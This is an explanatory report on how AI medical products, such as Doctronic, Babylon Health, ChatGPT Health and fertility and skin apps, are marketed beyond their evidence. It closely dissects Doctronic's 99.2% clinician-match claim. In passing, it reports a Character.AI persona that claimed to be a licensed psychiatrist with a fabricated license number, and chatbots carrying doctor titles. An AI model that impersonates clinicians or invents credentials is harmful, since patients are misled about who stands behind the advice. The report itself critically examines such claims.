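# Overclaiming in AI medical advice: why products are marketed beyond their evidence, and how commercial incentives hide the failures

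## What is an "AI doctor", and when does its marketing claim too much?

An "AI doctor" is software that a company presents to the public as doing a physician's work, such as naming the likely cause of a symptom or recommending a treatment. It is a marketing label, and a product may carry it whatever its legal status. Athni's *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals* lists it with "virtual physician" and "medical assistant" among the terms that companies now routinely use for tools that hold no medical license.

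AI has become strong at many diagnostic tasks, and some of what sellers promise is true. A marketing statement overclaims when it says or implies more than the evidence supports for that product in the advertised use. The advertised use matters because a company may have good results from written test cases and then advertise to a person at home with chest pain, who has to decide what to type and what to do with the reply.

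### The products

General chatbots are the most familiar kind, and some now have a health mode. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, at first for a small group of early users. People connect their medical records and fitness apps, and the chatbot uses them to explain a test result or help prepare for an appointment. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) includes a disclaimer that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". On July 23, the company began opening the feature to adult users across the US. More than 70% of early testers' health conversations took place outside the dedicated health space, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), so users can now let the chatbot consult their records in any conversation.

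Some AI services are dedicated to medicine. Doctronic offers free AI consultations around the clock and access to a licensed human doctor for a fee. In January 2026, it began a partnership with the state of Utah to automate routine prescription refills. Athni points out that the company markets an AI doctor but says in its disclaimers that it does not practice medicine or give medical advice. Larger firms are also buying into this market. In November 2026, Oura, which makes smart rings that track heart rate and breathing, announced plans to acquire Counsel Health, an AI-based primary care company (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *AI is coming for primary care*).

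A chatbot persona is a character with a name and a backstory, and some personas pose as clinicians. Users can build such characters on the platform Character.AI. According to a complaint Pennsylvania filed in May 2026, one called "Emilie" claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist trained at Imperial College London and gave a fabricated Pennsylvania license number.

Other apps assess one thing, such as a photograph of a mole or a laboratory result. Quest Diagnostics, an American testing company, has an AI companion built on Google's technology. It shows patients how their results have changed over time and prompts them to talk to a provider, according to *The tortoise and the hare of care*, a survey report from the digital-health investment and research firm Rock Health.

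### How the software answers a health question

Most current chatbots run on a large language model (LLM), an AI that developers train on huge collections of text to produce language. Developers then train it further on feedback about which answers are good. To reply, the model splits the user's message into short fragments and calculates how likely each possible next fragment is, given everything so far. It adds one and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Many products also let the model search the web or read connected records before it replies.

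This process produces smooth sentences whether or not their content is right. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, describe coherence as a property of the language model and no guarantee of accuracy. Specialists use "hallucination" for fluent, confident output that is wrong or made up. A model may also repeat guidance that doctors have abandoned, in the same tone it uses for settled knowledge. The quality of its advice can change with the wording of the question. A human adviser's hesitation is often a useful warning, but a reader of chatbot text may not get one.

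DeVerna and colleagues open with the case of a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet. He replaced table salt with sodium bromide and went into hospital with paranoia from bromide poisoning. His physicians could not retrieve the conversation, so nobody outside the exchange knows exactly what the chatbot wrote. One case cannot establish an error rate, but it does show how an answer about chemistry can become medical advice when a person acts on it.

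### How many people use them

The newest detailed survey is the Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), which polled 3,488 US adults between June 22 and 28, 2026. It found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. That decision is a form of triage, or deciding how urgently a person needs care, and where.

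Rock Health surveyed 8,000 adults in December 2025 and found that 32% had at some point asked a chatbot for health information, double the 16% of a year earlier. Later polls found similar figures. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF, reports that 32% had done so in the past year. *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*, from the polling firm SSRS, gives the sample as 1,343 adults interviewed between February 24 and March 2. In June, KFF (2026) reported that 29% turn to chatbots for health at least monthly.

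These numbers do not show a trend, because the pollsters asked different questions. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* does compare similar figures over time, and finds the biggest increases among adults 45 and older and first-time users. Having used a chatbot for health also falls well short of relying on one, and YouGov found that only 8% of Americans turn to AI first.

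OpenAI's worldwide count is far larger. OpenAI reported over 230 million people a week asking ChatGPT health and wellness questions in January 2026, and more than 300 million in July. The category is broad enough to include exercise routines, and outsiders cannot check the count because only the company can see the conversations.

People act on what they read. In Rock Health's survey, 40% of chatbot users had gone on to consult a health professional and 18% had adjusted their medication. Nearly three-quarters of these users had turned to ChatGPT, before OpenAI had launched a health product. Much of the demand therefore came before the health marketing, so advertising does not explain all of it.

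Kikuchi and colleagues found that 95% of chatbot health users call the information at least somewhat helpful. In a late-2025 poll by West Health and Gallup, 11% of recent users reported advice they believed was unsafe. Both figures measure users' impressions, so a person who was wrongly reassured and never found out would probably count as satisfied.

### Five forms of overclaim

The simplest way to overclaim is to use a professional title. Doctronic has called its product "the world's #1 AI doctor". To most people the word "doctor" implies a license and somebody who answers for mistakes, so a company that uses it is making a claim before citing any result. "Emilie" went further, with invented credentials. Delaware has barred AI from using protected titles such as physician or nurse, according to Rock Health's *Doctor Who?*. A wearables executive's talk of "completely autonomous self-driving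 doctors" at an industry conference in November 2026 was a forecast, which becomes an overclaim only if a seller applies it to a product on sale today.

Marketing claims can also take the form of an accuracy figure. As of May 2026, Doctronic's website stated that its treatment plans "match those of board-certified clinicians 99.2% of the time". A buyer cannot interpret such a number without knowing which cases the company used, who judged them and what counted as a match. Any evidence behind it may be sound for one task but of little use for judging how well the product does another.

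The same sentence also suggests equivalence with doctors. Whether such a claim holds depends on what the doctors in the comparison were doing, and on whether they could examine the patient or use their normal tools. Reports tend to omit these conditions when they repeat a result. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) had a headline about "real doctors", while its summary specified generalist physicians and controlled simulation conditions.

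Companies also cite "clinical" evidence that doesn't measure the product's results. Doctronic wrote that its AI was "trained exclusively on peer-reviewed medical sources". Peer review of those sources doesn't check the AI's advice, and a model trained on excellent papers can still give bad advice. Similarly, OpenAI's statement that more than 260 physicians helped to develop ChatGPT Health is evidence of effort but doesn't show how well the product performs.

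The hardest form of overclaiming to spot is silence about known failures. Suppose a company's tests show that its app misses a third of strokes, but the company advertises only the app's high average score. The advertisement is accurate, yet it badly misleads a customer with a numb arm. Doctronic did state on its page, in brackets, that the AI makes mistakes and that people should always use it together with licensed doctors. It did not describe the mistakes there or give their frequency beyond the match rate.

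### The evidence ladder

Current models do very well on many medical tests. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of complex cases in a simulation, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). IBTimes UK reported that it was more accurate than generalist physicians in a peer-reviewed study and chose tests with lower estimated costs. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) also rates AI highly at diagnosis, but says doctors are still better at weighing treatments. A marketing claim based on such results can be unsupported if the advertised task differs from the one studied. An evidence ladder with five rising levels of proof makes this gap easier to see.

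The lowest level is an exam score. Developers test the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions often taken from medical licensing exams. A high score shows that the model can recall and apply medical knowledge, but not whether it would notice a missing fact, because the examiner has already picked out the relevant facts and often lists the possible answers.

The next level is a vignette result. A vignette is a written patient case that testers use in place of a real patient. It can test reasoning from symptoms to a diagnosis, and harder versions make the system choose which tests to order. MAI-DxO's result and OpenAI's HealthBench both belong at this level. HealthBench avoids exam-style questions and scores replies against physician-written criteria, including whether the reply sends the person to care when it should. OpenAI reports that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on the professional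 version, which is good evidence of progress. But such tests measure a system before anyone uses it, as DeVerna and colleagues stress, and provide little evidence of what happens when real people use it.

Concordance is agreement between the AI's output and a clinician's. Doctronic's match rate is one example. Researchers can measure concordance on conversations with real patients, which are vaguer than written cases and so make a better test. But agreement does not show that either the AI or the clinician is correct, and a clinician who reads only the transcript will also miss whatever the patient left out.

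At the fourth level, researchers give members of the public a simulated scenario, let them talk to the chatbot and record what they decide to do, ideally comparing them with a group that doesn't use the chatbot. This tests the person and the software together, so it shows when users omit a key symptom or ignore good advice. However, the participants are not ill and have nothing at stake.

The highest level of evidence is outcomes in real patients. Researchers randomly assign people to the product or to their usual options, then count events such as delayed emergency care and unnecessary visits. Only this level can support a claim that the product makes people healthier.

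Take an invented app with the slogan "Knows when you need a doctor: 95% accurate". The results below are invented too.

| Level | What the company found | What it could truthfully advertise |
|---|---|---|
| Exam score | 950 of 1,000 exam questions right | "Scored 95% on medical exam questions" |
| Vignette result | Right urgency in 190 of 200 written cases | "Chose the right urgency in 95% of written test cases" |
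| Concordance | Doctors agreed with its advice in 475 of 500 real chats | "Doctors agreed with 95% of the advice they reviewed" |
| Lay users in a simulation | 65% chose the right urgency with the app, 60% with a search engine | "In a simulation, 5 more people in 100 chose correctly than with a search engine" |
| Outcomes in real patients | Fewer needless visits in a randomized trial, and no measured delay in emergencies | "Trial users made fewer needless visits, with no measured delay in emergencies" |

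The 95% figure is correct at the three lower levels, but the slogan overclaims at each of them. If 20 of the 200 cases in the vignette test were emergencies and all ten errors were among them, the app would have missed half the emergencies and still scored 95%. Giving advice that is less urgent than the case needs is called under-triage.

The concordance figure also doesn't measure how often the app was right. If the doctors were right in 90% of the chats, and each chat had one right answer, 95% agreement would be compatible with an app that was right anywhere from 85% to 95% of the time, depending on who was right in the 25 disagreements.

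The drop to 65% among lay users may have happened because people described the scenario badly or didn't follow the advice, rather than because the software reasoned worse. For a product that people use alone, the lower number is a better test of the slogan.

Even the trial could miss rare harms. If the app made a dangerous error once in 10,000 uses, a trial with 2,000 uses would probably not include one. The result would also apply only to the version tested, and versions change quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI answered health questions with GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for paying users, so a trial of one would not have been enough to judge the other.

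## What do sellers claim, and how often is the evidence missing?

The invented app's slogan applied a true figure to the wrong task. To find out how common this is among real sellers, researchers have read company websites and app-store pages and counted the sellers' claims and the evidence offered for them.

### Fertility AI

The newest of these counts covers companies that sell AI for in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which clinicians fertilize eggs in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. Their products score embryos and eggs from images, analyze sperm or suggest drug doses. Du and Zhang (2026), in *AI-assisted IVF company websites*, found 21 such companies by searching Google in English and Chinese and checking the abstracts of a 2022 European fertility conference. They saved the websites in August 2023, read ten of them to identify themes, and turned the themes into 22 questions.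 One author answered the questions for all 21 sites, and a second coder did the same independently for about 60% of them.

All 21 companies described benefits of their AI, and none named a risk of using it. Thirteen promised greater accuracy, ten a more efficient or standardized workflow, and six a quicker or cheaper route to pregnancy. Four wrote that their AI predicts better than experts do, and nine called their product unique or the first of its kind. Five linked their product to higher IVF success rates, and one of them described its software as "aimed to increase IVF success rates by an average of 15%". The word "aimed" makes the claim hard to disprove, but many patients would probably read the 15% as a result already achieved.

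Fifteen of the 21 (71%) cited published studies that they said validated the product, but only seven gave the sample size behind the AI and only five described how varied the data were. Such studies may show that the AI's scores predict which embryos will implant without showing that using the AI improves outcomes. Randomized trials are the strongest evidence, and Du and Zhang cite some in which AI for embryo selection and drug dosing did not meaningfully improve outcomes.

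They also call some of the advertising false, but their method can't establish that. They recorded what each site contained without checking each claim against the study behind it, and a trial of one company's software doesn't show whether another company's claims are true. Eighteen of the 21 companies also sold to clinics and professionals, so the claims usually reached patients through a clinician. Only two companies sold products that patients used with no clinician involved.

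### Mental health and skin apps

Sellers of consumer apps offered much less evidence. For *Using science to sell apps* (2019), Larsen, Huckvale and colleagues searched the Google and Apple app stores for five mental health topics, including depression and schizophrenia, and screened up to 40 top-ranked apps from each search. That left 73 consumer apps. The descriptions of 47 (64%) claimed that the app works, for example by improving symptoms or detecting a condition, and 32 used scientific language. Only two developers described evidence from their own app. One cited a published paper, which validated a questionnaire, not the app.

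Twenty-four descriptions named a specific technique, so the team searched the literature for evidence that each technique worked for the condition it was paired with. Of 49 pairings, 26 had positive evidence, 13 had unclear evidence and 10 had none that the team could find. The most common technique, cognitive behavioural therapy for depression or anxiety, was well supported. The second most common was "binaural beats", in which the listener hears a slightly different tone in each ear, and it had no support. Eight of the 24 apps relied on at least one technique without evidence. Evidence for a technique also doesn't show that the app works, because an app may advertise cognitive behavioural therapy and deliver something that barely resembles it.

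Larsen and colleagues also note that although reviews have found that tested apps reduce symptoms of depression and anxiety, most apps on sale have no such research behind them. The same worry applies to mental health chatbots such as Woebot and Wysa, which companies have offered directly to the public. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 101 articles about chatbots that act as therapists. Thirty-eight discussed whether the chatbots work, and 52 discussed safety, most often how a chatbot would respond to a user in crisis. Only 11 of the articles used empirical methods such as surveys, so the review shows what experts worry about better than it shows how often commercial chatbots lack evidence.

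Apps that assess photographs of the skin can delay cancer treatment by giving a false all-clear. *Current state of dermatology mobile applications with artificial intelligence features* (Wongvibulsin, Yan and colleagues, 2024) examined 41 apps, drawn from 909 search results in US app stores after removing duplicates and apps that did not use AI or did not deal with managing skin disease. Only five offered supporting evidence from a peer-reviewed journal, and fewer than 40% had any input from a dermatologist, according to MDedge's *AI in Clinical Dermatology* (2024). None had approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US. HealthDay's *AAD* (2024) reports that only two disclosed the lack of approval.

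Even when a product has published evidence, that evidence may be unfavorable. A study of 1,204 pigmented lesions tested SkinVision, an app with European certification. *Advancements in Diagnosis of Neoplastic and Inflammatory Skin Diseases* reports that the app flagged between 41% and 83% of the lesions it should have flagged and cleared between 60% and 83% of the rest. An auditor who only checks whether a study exists would count this one in SkinVision's favor.

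### Chatbots with a doctor's title

*Generative AI's healthcare professional role creep* (Chu, Modi and colleagues, 2025) reports a September 2024 search of OpenAI's GPT store, where people publish customized versions of ChatGPT. The search found 1,055 with a health purpose, of which 624 (59%) had a professional title in the name or description. "Doctor GPT", for instance, offered "potential diagnosis". None of the 1,055 appeared on the American, European or Australian lists of approved AI devices. The 59% is probably too high for health chatbots in general, because the search terms included "doctor", "nurse" and "therapist".

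Chu and colleagues also asked the ten most-used chatbots what research showed that they were safe. Two declined to answer and eight could not name any specific evidence. This is a weak test, since a chatbot may have no information about how its maker tested it. The team accepts that many of these products need no approval if they only provide information. They object mainly to the names, because many countries restrict who may use a title such as "doctor", yet many products in the store had such titles in their names.

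In June 2023, the Hong Kong company Z APPs released Health Tracker: BP Monitor, an app with a chatbot called "AI Doctor" that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The chatbot could suggest diagnoses and treatment plans, and users needed credits to ask it questions. A year later the app had an estimated 5 million downloads and an average rating of 4.4 out of 5, according to *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, which calls it unapproved and unsafe. In mainland China, the technology company iFLYTEK has an app whose listed functions include disease diagnosis and medication guidance, according to *Harnessing an Artificial Intelligence–Based Large Language Model*. These two examples show that such products exist in other markets, but not how common they are there.

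### Startups and cleared devices

In *Assessing the Clinical Robustness of Digital Health Startups*, Day, Shah and colleagues (2022) counted the quantified claims on the websites of 224 US companies that had raised at least $2 million in a funding round. They then searched public registers for clinical trials and FDA filings under each company's name. Ninety-eight companies (44%) had neither. But 43% of all the companies made no quantified claims, so many of those without evidence were not claiming measured results. Thirty-two companies (14%) made at least one clinical claim and had no trial or filing. Across all 224, the amount of evidence explained only about 2% of the variation in how many clinical claims a company made.

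Four employees of Included Health, a digital health company, objected to this measure in *A Narrow Definition of Clinical Robustness* (Marshall, Yurkovic and colleagues, 2023). They argued that it ignores accreditation and externally validated methods, and that it is a poor fit for companies whose services don't need FDA approval. They have an interest in the matter, but the objection is fair. The measure can also be too generous, because it counted trials that found no benefit as much as trials that found one.

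Some sellers' claims match the official documents. In *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs compared the marketing of 119 medical devices with the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears a device for sale. The two were consistent for 96 devices (81%). The marketing for another eight hinted at AI with words such as "smart", and the marketing for the other 15 (13%) advertised AI that the FDA summary did not mention. MammoScreen, which looks for signs of breast cancer in mammograms, was one of the 96, since the company advertises AI and the FDA summary describes it.

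The 81% makes the industry look slightly better than it should, because 52 of the 96 consistent devices mentioned AI in neither place and so had no AI claim to get wrong. Of the 67 devices whose sellers advertised or hinted at AI, 44 (about two-thirds) were consistent. The comparison also checks only whether the cleared product contained AI, not whether it was accurate. Evidence of better health is rare even among cleared products. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* covers every AI device on the FDA's list up to December 5, 2025, and its title is its main finding.

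### From counts to a rate

In these audits, between 3% and 71% of products or companies had evidence. Much of that variation is because the researchers differed in what they accepted as evidence.

| Audit | Sample | What counted as evidence | Share that had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen and colleagues | 73 mental health apps | Results from the app itself, in the store description | 3% |
| Wongvibulsin and colleagues | 41 skin apps | Support from a peer-reviewed journal | 12% |
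| Day and colleagues | 224 startups | At least one registered trial or FDA filing | 56% |
| Du and Zhang | 21 IVF companies | A statement on the website that published studies validate the product | 71% |

An app can have evidence that its app-store description doesn't cite, because descriptions are short and developers may keep the references elsewhere. *Education on Depression in Mental Health Apps* looked inside 58 depression apps and found references, a named author or links to reputable websites in 30 of them (52%). These supported the information in the app, but not any claim that using it helps.

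For the same reason, auditors and customers can overlook disclaimers. Of 29 top-rated depression apps in *Functionality of Top-Rated Mobile Apps for Depression*, 19 had a medical disclaimer, but 11 of those had it only in the terms of use. Some disclaimers also conflict with the product's purpose. *How AI should be used in radiology* covers 139 official statements of what a radiology product is for. Fifty-six included a disclaimer, and the researchers judged that 13 of these disclaimers contradicted the stated purpose, for instance by ruling out diagnostic use of a tool meant to aid diagnosis.

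Disagreement between coders is a smaller problem. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Du and Zhang report values from 0.83 to 1 for their questions, and Larsen and colleagues report 0.78 for the decision about which apps to include. But even perfect agreement that a website contains the words "aimed to increase" doesn't show whether patients take them as a promise, and neither team asked patients.

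The samples are biased in different directions. A search for professional titles overrepresents products that overclaim, while a scientific conference probably overrepresents companies that do research. Top-ranked apps are not typical of the whole store, but they are the ones people are most likely to download.

The figures are closer together if we count only cases with a more specific sign of a mismatch than a missing citation. Eleven percent of the mental health apps named a technique for which the team found no evidence. Thirteen percent of the devices had marketing that mentioned AI when the FDA summary did not, and 14% of the startups made clinical claims with no trial or filing. Among the IVF companies, 24% advertised higher success rates, which trials in that field have not shown. These figures shouldn't be averaged, because they measure different failings in different markets, but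 they suggest that overclaiming of this kind is common but far from universal. Omitting unfavorable information seems much more common. None of the 21 IVF companies mentioned the risks of AI, and 39 of the 41 skin apps did not disclose that they lacked approval.

These numbers don't measure how often sellers of today's AI doctors lack evidence for their claims. Most of the data are from before 2024, and none of the audits took a random sample of these products and compared each claim with all the seller's evidence for it.

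### Babylon Health

Outsiders could make that comparison for Babylon Health because the company published its study. The British firm offered doctors' appointments, including to National Health Service patients, and a chatbot for checking symptoms. In June 2018, at the Royal College of Physicians in London, it announced that its AI could give health advice "on-par with practicing clinicians", as reported in LondonLovesBusiness' *Babylon AI achieves equivalent accuracy with human doctors in global healthcare first* (2018). The company said the AI had scored 81% on questions from the final exam for trainee general practitioners (GPs). Real doctors averaged 72%, according to Pulse's *Babylon claims its in-app clinical advice is ‘on par’ with GPs*.

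The system was not an LLM but software that calculated the likeliest causes of what a user reported. It used a map, built by medical experts, of how diseases, symptoms and risk factors are connected, with a probability for each link. The company's own paper, *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018), reports two small tests rather than an exam score of 81%. The AI got 13 of 15 cases right (87%) on a test styled after the written paper and 27 of 36 (75%) on one styled after the practical exam. An answer counted as right if the correct condition was anywhere in the AI's top three. The 81% is probably the simple average of those two percentages. Pooling all 51 cases would give 78%. The paper gives 72% as the exam's average pass mark, so it was not the average score of the doctors who sat it.

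The Royal College of General Practitioners, which sets the exam, called the comparison "dubious". It told Pulse that the questions came from revision material and did not necessarily represent the range or standard of the real exam. Razzaki and colleagues had themselves written that the result did not show the AI could pass the full exam, and that Babylon had not yet released the version they tested.

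The paper's main experiment compared the AI with seven human doctors, using 100 written cases. GPs, some of them Babylon employees, played the patients in consultations with both. The AI's list of possible conditions included the right one in 80% of cases, against an average of 84% for the doctors. Its advice on urgency was safe in 97% of cases, against 93% for the doctors. These are respectable results for a simulation, but Coiera (2018), in *Paper Review*, pointed out that every case involved a condition the system already covered, and that the company had not tested whether the differences could be due to chance. The result also depended heavily on one doctor who did much worse than the rest. Without that doctor, the humans come out ahead on every measure of diagnosis in the main comparison, although on one of them the margin is only 44.7% to 44.4%.

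Fraser, Coiera and Wong (2018) took the criticism to *The Lancet* that November in *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, objecting that doctors rather than patients had entered the symptoms. They saw no "convincing evidence" that Babylon's system could outperform doctors in a realistic situation, and thought it might do significantly worse, according to Digital Health's *Review says Babylon’s AI claims lack ‘convincing evidence’* (2018). They did credit it with a possible improvement on the average symptom checker. Babylon's chief scientist replied, accurately, that Babylon's paper had called for larger real-world studies and had never claimed that the AI was better than doctors in natural settings. But the company's founder, Ali Parsa, had told the public that anyone could now have free health advice "on par with top-rated practising clinicians".

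In a later comparison using the same top-three standard, Babylon's app listed the correct condition in 32% of written cases, while GPs did so in 82%, according to MedCity News. A competitor, Ada Health, paid for the study, and its own app scored highest among the apps, at 70.5%. The apps differed in which conditions they could assess, so the 32% doesn't measure reasoning alone. Ada's figure is still a useful contrast, because the company funded a study that put its own product 11.5 points below doctors.

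Babylon joined the New York Stock Exchange in 2021 by merging with a shell company. UKTN (2023) puts its value at the time at $4.2 billion, and Healthcare Dive puts it at $3.5 billion. Babylon lost $221.4 million in 2022, according to Medical Device Network. After a planned merger fell through, two of its US subsidiaries filed for liquidation on August 9, 2023. The British business entered administration, an insolvency procedure, later that month, and the American company eMed bought it for £500,000, according to HLTH's *Bankrupt digital health company Babylon sells U.K. assets for just $620,000* (2023).

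According to a teaching case from the business school INSEAD, Babylon went bankrupt after years of warnings that its technology was overhyped and not properly tested. But the immediate causes were heavy losses, weak revenue and $380.5 million owed to one lender, so the bankruptcy is poor evidence about the chatbot. The case against the 2018 claim rests instead on the company's own study.

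## How does a company study become an advertising claim?

In August 2026, Doctronic was still advertising that its AI's plans "match" those of clinicians "99.2% of the time". This figure has a better basis than Babylon's exam score because it comes from visits by real patients. It was published in a preprint (a paper that its authors post online themselves) titled *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025). All eight authors own equity in the company. The figure is accurate for one result, but the advertising leaves out much of what that result means.

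### The study behind the 99.2%

The study covered 500 consecutive telehealth visits in the first week of March 2025, for non-emergency complaints such as sinusitis and influenza. Each patient first had a text chat with the AI, which took a medical history and wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan for tests and treatment. The patient then had a video visit with a clinician, who wrote a second note. The clinicians were doctors or advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners.

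An LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4.0, then compared the two plans for each patient. It classed 496 of the 500 pairs as compatible, which is 99.2%.

Everyone in the sample went on to see a clinician. Hayat and colleagues excluded incomplete chats and visits that lacked either note, so their results don't cover people who use only the free chat. Those people rely most on the AI's advice, and they read the same claim on the website.

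### What the clinicians had already read

The clinicians received the AI's note before they met the patient. Hayat and colleagues acknowledge that this may have pushed them towards the AI's view through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The study had no comparison group of clinicians working without the note, so nobody can calculate how much of the 99.2% anchoring explains.

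Experiments elsewhere suggest that the effect can be large. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from an AI. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so these figures don't carry over directly to everyday practice.

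In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested a real system with 46 physicians, who answered dermatology questions, saw an LLM's answer with its sources, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 correct ones. When the physician had been right and the LLM wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought that no cited source supported the LLM, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought that at least one did. Time pressure may make matters worse, since *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found that it was associated with stronger anchoring.

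Anchoring does not always occur, however. In the randomized trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some doctors received an LLM's report before the consultation. The researchers could not reliably tell their notes from those of doctors without a report, and found no significant differences in diagnoses or treatment plans. Anchoring could therefore have had anything from a negligible to a large effect in Doctronic's study.

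Seeing the AI's opinion first can also be good for patients. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 clinicians to consult an AI either before or after forming their own view of written cases. Those who consulted it before scored 85% and those who consulted it after scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians using conventional resources scored 75%. Giving clinicians the note may have been sensible care, but it meant their plans were no longer an independent check on the AI's.

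### What counted as a match

The preprint includes four pairs of notes in full. In one, a 41-year-old woman had a sore throat, an upset stomach and a headache. The AI ranked a viral infection as most likely and strep throat third. It recommended a strep test, with an antibiotic if the result was positive. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had strep, which the AI's note does not mention, and decided to treat the mother for it too. Under "Plan", the clinician wrote "Reviewed plan of care from intake with patient".

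"Intake" almost certainly means the AI's interview and note, because the clinicians' notes repeatedly refer to the intake for the patient's history. The judge was therefore comparing the AI's plan with a sentence that referred back to that same plan, and counted them as agreeing. Yet the AI and the clinician had disagreed about the most likely cause, and apparently about whether to wait for a test before giving an antibiotic. One example can't show how often this happened in the other visits, but the company chose it to illustrate its method.

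The judge's instructions, which the preprint includes, made it easy for two plans to count as matching. Plans matched if their general approach was similar, or if one contained everything in the other plus extra steps. They also matched if only one called for a test before treatment, provided that both agreed on the final treatment. A one-phrase plan could match a page-long one. The AI's plans were long and often covered several possible diagnoses, so many of them would have contained whatever the clinician chose.

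Hayat and colleagues call this comparison their primary safety measure and report that the judge found the plans "guideline-concordant". But the printed instructions do not include checking whether either plan is safe or follows a guideline, so two plans with the same dangerous mistake would have counted as a match.

The judge could also be too strict. For a man with food sticking in his throat, both notes recommended an endoscopy and continued acid-reducing medicine, but the judge classed the plans as incompatible. The AI had also suggested a CT scan and blood tests, but under the judge's rules, extra steps should not have prevented a match.

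Researchers increasingly use one LLM to grade another's medical output, because expert reviewers are slow and expensive. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 such studies. Where researchers checked the LLM judges against human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied widely between tasks. The biases listed in the review include favoring longer answers and overrating fluent but weak reasoning.

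Newer models are better judges on some tasks but still unreliable on others. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), Claude agreed with physicians on 91% of scores for emergency-room cases, while physicians agreed with one another on 88%. On a different set of diagnostic cases, Gemini agreed with physicians 68% of the time, but Claude and GPT-5 agreed with them only 28% to 30%. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four LLM judges with clinicians on 50 answers, and all four were more lenient than the stricter clinician.

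A company that uses an LLM judge therefore needs to show that the judge works for the specific task. Hayat and colleagues had people check randomly selected pairs while developing the instructions, but they don't report how often those people agreed with the judge.

### The figures that did not reach the slogan

Other results from the same 500 visits were less favorable. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 405 visits (81%), and at least one of its top four matched in 477 (95.4%). The LLM judge also rated, from 0 to 10, how similarly a doctor would understand the patient from each note. The average was 6.1, on a scale where 4 to 6 means "moderate differences" and 7 to 9 means close clinical agreement.

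Someone who asks an AI doctor what is wrong with them would probably find the 81% more useful than the 99.2%. But the 81% also depends on the judge's rules, which counted "leg swelling", a symptom with many harmless causes, as a match for "deep vein thrombosis", a blood clot that can kill.

One physician then reviewed the pairs in which the judge had found different top diagnoses. The preprint lists 97 such pairs, although 405 matches in 500 visits should leave 95. The reviewer preferred the AI's note in 35 pairs and the clinician's in nine. They found the diagnoses to be the same in another 36, and counting those as matches would raise agreement on the top diagnosis to about 88%. They could not decide about the other 17. According to the abstract, the diagnoses "were equivalent in the remaining cases", but this counts the 17 undecided pairs as equivalent.

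A score of 35 to nine is encouraging for the AI, but it comes from a single reviewer who could recognize the AI's notes by their style. The reviewer also saw only pairs with different diagnoses, so nobody looked for mistakes that the AI and the clinician shared.

### A stricter definition of agreement

A study of a similar service shows how much the result can depend on the definition. K Health, an American company, supplies the AI for a virtual clinic it runs with Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital system. The software is a set of models trained on records of earlier visits, not an LLM. It asks the patient about 25 questions, then offers the doctor a diagnosis and recommendations. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) compared those recommendations with what the doctors did in 461 visits.

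A visit counted as agreement only if the AI and the doctors matched on the group of diagnoses, the type and dose of any drug, the laboratory tests, and both urgent and non-urgent referrals. By that standard, they agreed in 262 visits (56.8%).

| Study | What had to match | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Hayat and colleagues | General approach to treatment | 99.2% |
| Hayat and colleagues | At least one of the AI's top four diagnoses | 95.4% |
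| Hayat and colleagues | Top diagnosis | 81% |
| Zeltzer and colleagues | Diagnosis group, drugs and doses, tests and referrals | 56.8% |

The definition does not explain the whole gap between the studies, because they also tested different systems on different patients. Cedars-Sinai's doctors had to scroll down to see the AI's suggestions and may often not have looked, so anchoring was probably weaker there.

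Reviewers rated K Health's AI higher than the doctors despite the lower number. Zeltzer and colleagues asked experienced physicians to review all 199 disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, with at least two reviewers for each case. With the ratings weighted for the sampling, the reviewers judged the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the doctors' decisions optimal in 67.1%. They judged 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the doctors' decisions potentially harmful. If the AI had copied the doctors every time, its agreement would have been perfect, but its share of optimal recommendations would have dropped by ten percentage points.

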